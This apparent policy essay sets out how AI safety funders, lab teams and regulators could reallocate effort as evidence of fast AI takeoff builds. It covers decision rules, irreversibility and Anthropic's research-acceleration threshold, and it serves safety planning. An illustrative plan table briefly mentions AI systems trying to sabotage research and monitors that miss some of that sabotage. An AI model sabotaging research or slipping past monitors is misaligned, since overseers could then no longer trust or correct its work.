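*H*(*p*) is greatest, at 1, when *p* is one half, and zero when the outcome is certain. The value of a question is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty afterwards. In the worked example, the uncertainty is *H*(0.3) = 0.88 before the reading and averages 0.65 afterwards, so the signal removes about 27 per cent of it.

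Real questions remove much less. The best one McCaslin and colleagues found, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, would remove 6.3 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites would remove 0.3 per cent. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

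An indicator that removes only a few per cent of the uncertainty can still matter to a planner close to the switch point. If the alarm in the example sounded in 60 per cent of fast takeoffs and 40 per cent of slow ones, it would remove less than 3 per cent of the uncertainty but still be worth 0.32 to a planner who could act on it at once.

The study is only preliminary evidence that the method works. Just eight people rated most of the questions, and some ratings were snap judgements made in a minute or less. The ratings also record how people expected to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they actually do until the questions are answered. The interviews and question-writing took so much labour that McCaslin and colleagues recommend a process of this size only for especially important topics.

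Superforecasters also seemed to prefer questions about concrete harm, while experts seemed to value questions about both harm and AI's abilities, and about whether developers had managed to align it. Questions about harm have a disadvantage for decisions about takeoff, because by the time AI has caused large-scale deaths, it may be too late for most of the work that the answers would justify. The method's score doesn't penalize questions that are answered late, so planners should add a penalty.

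Planners could adapt the method by replacing extinction with a precise question about takeoff speed, then scoring each possible indicator by its effect on their decision. For the planner who starts at 0.3 and can switch freely, watching for an event with a 2 per cent chance of happening is worth 0.15 if the event would raise the probability of a fast takeoff to 95 per cent. Watching for an event with a 25 per cent chance is worth 0.80, even though it would raise the probability to only 60 per cent. Repeating METR's measurement at several companies is more like watching for the second event, because an unusually high result is quite possible and would change many people's plans.

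AI might eventually make it easy to find such questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. For each one, the model had to propose a smaller question whose answer would arrive within a 30-day window and change the odds on the main question. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved around the time of the answer. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did only slightly better than a baseline that picked random times, and the weaker models did no better than chance. But scores rose closely with general ability, and companies have since released much stronger models. Takeoff is still a harder test than a market that reacts within days, because the main question may stay open for years and planners have to judge a proposed indicator before anyone knows the answer.

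## What should trigger a reallocation, and how large should it be?

For most planners, the best approach is to put some effort into each kind of work from the start, then shift more of it in stages as evidence builds. Each stage needs an indicator reading that starts it, an amount of effort to move, and a different reading that reverses it. Work that takes years has to start before any of these readings arrive. The most prominent real-world trigger, Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, falls well short of these requirements. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July, its own executives judge whether the company has crossed it, and crossing it doesn't commit the company to moving any stated amount of effort.

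### Four rules for the same evidence

Suppose a funder starts with 20 per cent of its budget in technical work and reviews the division every quarter. Over five quarters, its estimated probability of a fast takeoff goes from 20 per cent to 50, 30, 60 and then 80. It could follow any of four rules:

- **Proportional:** the technical share always equals the probability.
- **Fixed trigger:** the share jumps to 80 per cent once the probability reaches 70 per cent.
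- **Staged:** the share rises to 40, 60 and 80 per cent when the probability reaches 45, 60 and 75 per cent, and falls again only if the probability drops below 25 per cent.
- **Hedge:** half the budget goes to technical work from the start and stays there.

| Quarter | Probability of a fast takeoff | Proportional | Fixed trigger | Staged | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
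| 2 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Total moved, in percentage points | | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Technical work receives an average of 48 per cent of the budget under both the proportional and staged rules, but the staged rule requires moving 40 per cent less money. In the third quarter, the proportional funder cancels technical projects that it started three months earlier, then has to replace them in the fourth. If the probability had risen steadily, the proportional funder would have wasted nothing.

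The fixed trigger also avoids unnecessary moves, but this funder would have only 20 per cent of its budget in technical work if takeoff came in the fourth quarter. The hedger is the best prepared for a takeoff in the first quarter and never has to reallocate. But it ignores even very strong evidence, so hedging alone makes sense mainly when a funder expects any useful signal to arrive too late.

The right size of a move also depends on how quickly extra work loses value. Suppose that technical work helps only in a fast takeoff, that sociotechnical work helps only in a slow one, and that each doubling of effort brings the same extra benefit. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff and *x* is the technical share, the funder should maximise

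*p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*)

The best share is then *x* = *p*, so the proportional rule is exact if switching is free. If each extra unit of work were worth as much as the last, the funder should put everything into one kind of work and change over completely at the switch point. In an intermediate case, where the benefit grows with the square root of effort, the best technical share would be 16 per cent when *p* is 30 per cent and 69 per cent when *p* is 60 per cent. A funder whose best projects already have enough money should therefore make smaller moves than one with many good projects still waiting for money.

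### Why irreversible costs justify waiting

Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) explains why firms often wait longer to enter or leave a market than a simple comparison of costs and revenue would suggest. For example, a firm might pay 4 to enter a market, and then 1 a year to make one unit a year. If the interest rate is 2.5 per cent, the entry cost is equivalent to 0.1 a year. By the simple comparison, the firm should enter when the price is above 1.10 and leave when it is below 1.

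But suppose the price also moves up or down unpredictably by about 10 per cent a year. In Dixit's model, the firm should then enter only when the price reaches 1.47 and leave only when it falls to 0.77. If it enters at 1.15, the price may soon fall and the entry cost will have been wasted, but if it waits, it can still enter later. Once in the market, it should put up with some losses, because it would have to pay 4 again to return. Between the two prices, the firm should keep doing what it is already doing. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that even small irreversible costs can cause a lot of it.

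By the same reasoning, a safety planner should have separate thresholds for moving and moving back. In the earlier example, the planner should prefer mostly technical work when *p* is above one third, because that work is worth 12*p* − 4 units more than mostly sociotechnical work. If each switch loses 1 unit of value, the planner should move to technical work only when *p* is above 42 per cent, and move back only when it is below 25 per cent.

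The chance to learn more pushes these thresholds further apart. Suppose *p* is 45 per cent and the planner can't undo a move. Switching immediately is worth 12 × 0.45 − 4 − 1 = 0.4 units. The planner could instead wait for another reading from an indicator that sets off an alarm in 80 per cent of fast takeoffs and 20 per cent of slow ones, and switch only if there is an alarm. That is worth

0.36 × 8 − 0.11 × 4 − 0.47 × 1 = 1.97

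Here 0.36 is the probability of a fast takeoff with an alarm, 0.11 is the probability of a slow takeoff with an alarm, and 0.47 is their sum. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay eliminates more than about 55 per cent of what the switch would gain in a fast takeoff.

Dixit's firm can always enter the market a year later, but a safety planner who waits may lose the chance to act. Waiting three months for better evidence does little harm if takeoff takes ten years, but if it takes six months, the wait could use up most of the time in which reallocation would help. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to wait before dismantling a specialised team, but a poor reason to delay preparation that takes few resources.

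### Signposts and lead times

Water planners in the Netherlands have to decide on dykes and reservoirs without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, sets out a way to plan under such uncertainty and applies it to the Rhine delta. Planners begin with actions that make sense now and map out those that could follow. They also choose signposts to monitor and a trigger for each later action.

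The method depends on finding the conditions under which present measures would stop achieving their goals, which Haasnoot and colleagues call an adaptation tipping point. A dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen decades earlier in one scenario than in another. Planners can therefore agree on what to do at half a metre without agreeing on when that will happen. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones.

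Reallocating effort takes time, so the trigger has to come before the point at which present arrangements would fail. Suppose a safety funder thinks that they would fail if AI progress reached four times its old pace, and that the pace is doubling every year. A response that takes six months should then be triggered at 4 / 2^0.5, or about 2.8 times the old pace, and one that takes eighteen months at 4 / 2^1.5, or about 1.4 times.

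If the pace doubled every six months, the trigger for the eighteen-month response would be half the old pace. AI progress is already faster than that, so the funder should start immediately. An organisation therefore needs several triggers. It can wait for a high reading before moving chips, which takes days, but it should act on a much lower one when it has to recruit and train people. A broad law takes so long that its supporters have little time to wait for any reading.

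### The case for acting before the signal

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work on a distant danger. One reason to wait is that people understand a danger better as it gets closer, so later work is less likely to solve the wrong problem. For example, an evaluation designed in 2020 for the AI of 2027 would probably have tested the wrong abilities.

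Ord also gave three reasons to start early: a new field is easier to steer than an established one, people who improve their skills early can use them for longer, and early efforts to grow the field can multiply the labour available later. By this reasoning, a planner should recruit, train and set research priorities before the signal, and leave more of the work on particular models until those models exist.

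Serial work also has to start early. If a method for checking AI researchers requires three six-month experiments, each dependent on the last, developing it takes eighteen months however many people work on it. A surge of money after an alarm could pay for many such projects at once, but none of them would finish within a year.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled how quickly funders should spend their money. They tentatively concluded that funders concerned about AGI should together spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and up to 35 per cent in some cases. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3 per cent. Their model predates AI agents that can do safety research. These agents strengthen the case for saving some money to buy AI labour later, but mainly for work that AI can do well and people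 can check.

A planner should also give more weight to futures in which the work can still change the outcome. Suppose the conditions that made the proportional rule correct still hold, except that work aimed at a fast takeoff matters *k* times as much as work aimed at a slow one. The best share for fast takeoff is then

*x* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20 per cent, the best share is 43 per cent when *k* is 3 and 11 per cent when *k* is one half. Two planners who agree on how likely a fast takeoff is could therefore choose shares that differ almost fourfold. One might choose a high *k* because few people are ready for a fast takeoff, so each extra person matters more. The other might choose a low *k* because there would be too little time to finish anything.

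This weighting is easy to abuse. A campaigner might assume that takeoff is fast, that governments will agree to a pause, and that companies will comply, because the campaign would achieve most in that case. If each assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only 12.5 per cent. The campaign may still be worthwhile, but the campaigner should multiply its benefit by that probability before comparing it with other work.

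### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Anthropic would also cross it if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was automating research.

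This second route has four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

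Twice the pace means two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the old pace.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what Anthropic wrote about the threshold in successive versions of its filing for a share sale. Together with its other documents and the outside assessments, they give this sequence:

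| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Its filing warns that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admits that it has previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
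| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, puts that model below the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain |
| 10 November | A new version of the filing states that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements can both be true. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, whereas the documentation assesses only one existing model. Zinner observes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date or size for the expected acceleration. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

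The dispute is partly about dates. METR's judgement concerns the models Anthropic had in July, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra relied on METR's findings for the year to October, which were that progress had roughly doubled in pace and that AI was by then probably the main cause. Cotra works at METR, but the conclusion was Cotra's own, based on the public report and Anthropic's policy.

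Letting a company act on its expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores are a lagging indicator. But outsiders can check those expectations only if they can see the forecasts behind them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

### Vague baselines

Until April, the policy described the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift in the spring, so if the threshold referred to productivity, the company might already have crossed it. The current policy excludes that interpretation.

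In July, Anthropic also addressed the case where AI contributes a great deal but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress are declining. Suppose a company gained 15 points a year on a capability index before AI helped, still gains 15 now, and would gain only 7 without AI. AI has more than doubled the company's pace, but the company isn't accelerating, so it doesn't meet the threshold in the revised policy. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a planner should still want to know about such a case, because the pace could rise sharply if the other sources recovered.

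Even people describing the same finding used different baselines. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Cotra compared the latest year with the twelve months before it. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires the baseline to be Anthropic's fastest sustained pace. If that pace was 20% faster than the average over METR's period, the doubling METR measured would be a 1.7-fold acceleration under the policy.

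The revised policy took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's assessment date for Anthropic's models. There were good reasons for the change, and the policy openly states that the threshold has been hard to define. But rewording a threshold when a reading is close to it will make outsiders suspicious. A company could avoid that suspicion by reporting the next reading under both the old and the new wording.

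### Who decides, and what they would prefer to find

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both are co-founders, as Brinsa notes. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and trust need to explicitly approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

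In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, arguing that they can miss new dangers or be too cautious. It instead required a positive case that its models were far enough from each threshold. A critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the policy now depended on the personal judgement of the company's leaders. No test written in 2024 would have captured all the evidence METR used in 2026, but judgement is a weak constraint when the people using it have a large stake in the answer. A better arrangement would let experts use their judgement but give the final decision to people who don't work for the company.

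Crossing the threshold also has consequences that a company might want to avoid. If a risk report covers models above the threshold and leaves out information that readers need, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a nearly complete version of the report. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it has promised to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

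These consequences create an incentive to interpret the indicators as low, though there is no proof that Anthropic did so. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" in August, because a private indicator implied 1.97. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The error was small, but it happened to support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence.

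The share filing creates different incentives, because a company selling shares may want to impress investors and has legal reasons to disclose risks. So the November wording could have been stronger than August's even without new evidence about AI. Using a single published estimate in every document would make such differences easier to detect.

A yes-or-no threshold at exactly two also makes small errors matter too much. A planner should instead act when the probability of having crossed it is higher than

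*C* / (*C* + *M*)

where *C* is the cost of acting unnecessarily and *M* is the cost of failing to act when action was needed. If failing to act would be four times as costly, the planner should act at a probability of 20 per cent. Anthropic's private estimate in August would probably have triggered action under this rule.

### Reviews and redactions

Outside review helps only if the reviewers can publish what they find. In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if no review had been published, readers couldn't have known whether Anthropic had blocked one or nobody had written one.

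For the assessment of accelerating research, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. The policy's rules for mandatory reviews go further. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish whatever they like, including criticism of Anthropic, and they must assess whether the redactions were justified. These rules are good, but they apply automatically only after Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. The trust can ask for a review earlier, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

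Congress could also subpoena Anthropic, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. Legislators could then see METR's full report without the company's permission, but they would have to keep the details from competitors.

### An alarm without a stated response

Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to keep detailed records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and systematically test its models' alignment. The policy doesn't specify how many people or how much computing power would move to these projects. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

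The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. They include security strong enough to resist the most capable governments, and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them alone, because a developer that paused by itself might let less careful rivals take the lead. That is a serious argument against a large unilateral slowdown, but a much weaker one against moving a few per cent of research compute to safety, which would hardly affect Anthropic's competitive position.

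In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but it wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also had no plans to release a powerful internal model. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use it to speed up its own research.

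For now, the threshold is more useful as a warning than as a trigger for reallocation. The policy suggests that Anthropic could add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses. For example, the company could reserve 8 per cent of its research compute for safety once AI had probably sped up progress by 50 per cent, and 12 per cent once the pace had doubled.

### An illustrative plan

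The plan below is illustrative. Its thresholds and amounts are judgements, and a real organisation would have to set its own. "Pace" means the speed of AI progress at one company relative to the fastest speed that company sustained before AI contributed much to research. The funder has a yearly grant budget, the laboratory team has 40 interpretability researchers, and the regulator has 100 staff.

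| Who | Indicators to combine | Reading | Action | Size of move | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, first stage | Outside estimates of pace; how often people intervene in AI's research | Pace at one company is probably at least 1.5, and interventions on day-long tasks have fallen by a third in six months | Fund technical projects that can finish within a year, and tools for verifying a pause | 10% of the budget, from uncommitted money | Two estimates in a row below 1.2 |
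| Funder, second stage | Pace at several companies; growth in their computing power | Pace is at least 2 at two companies and still rising, while computing power grows as usual | Expand the projects that have produced results | Another 20% of the budget | Pace below 1.5 at both companies for a year |
| Laboratory team | Uplift of safety and capability researchers; tests in which an AI tries to sabotage research | Capability uplift is 1.5 times safety uplift, or monitors miss more than 5% of the sabotage | Move researchers to monitoring AI that does research | 10 people immediately, and 10 more if the reading lasts three months | Monitors miss less than 1% for two model generations and the uplifts are about equal |
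| Regulator, if takeoff looks faster | Confidential company data on pace; an outside check | At least a 20% chance that pace has reached 2 at any company | Place inspectors in AI companies and draft emergency powers | 15 staff | Less than a 5% chance at every company for a year |
| Regulator, if takeoff looks slower | Pace; daily AI use by industry | Pace is below 1.2 at every leading company for a year, and daily use in an industry has doubled | Move staff from AI companies to inspecting how that industry uses AI | 15 staff | Pace probably above 1.5 at any company |

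Whether a planner should wait for both indicators or act on either one depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suppose each of two indicators detects 80 per cent of fast takeoffs and gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of slow ones, and their errors are independent. Waiting for both reduces false alarms to 4 per cent of slow takeoffs, but detects only 64 per cent of fast ones. Acting on either detects 96 per cent of fast takeoffs, but gives false alarms in 36 per cent of slow ones. The funder waits for both because cancelled grants are hard to restore, while the laboratory team acts on either because its researchers can return to their old projects fairly easily.

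The regulator needs the least certainty before acting because drafting emergency powers it never uses does less harm than lacking them when they are needed. It keeps most of its staff in their current roles so that an error in either direction doesn't leave hospitals or AI companies without oversight.

METR's estimate for Anthropic would probably be enough for the regulator to act now. It would also meet the first half of the funder's first condition, unless Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was well above METR's baseline. The funder couldn't check the second half without regular figures on how often people intervene. The funder's second stage requires a comparable assessment of another company, which nobody has published. Helping to pay for that assessment would be a sensible early use of the funder's uncommitted money.
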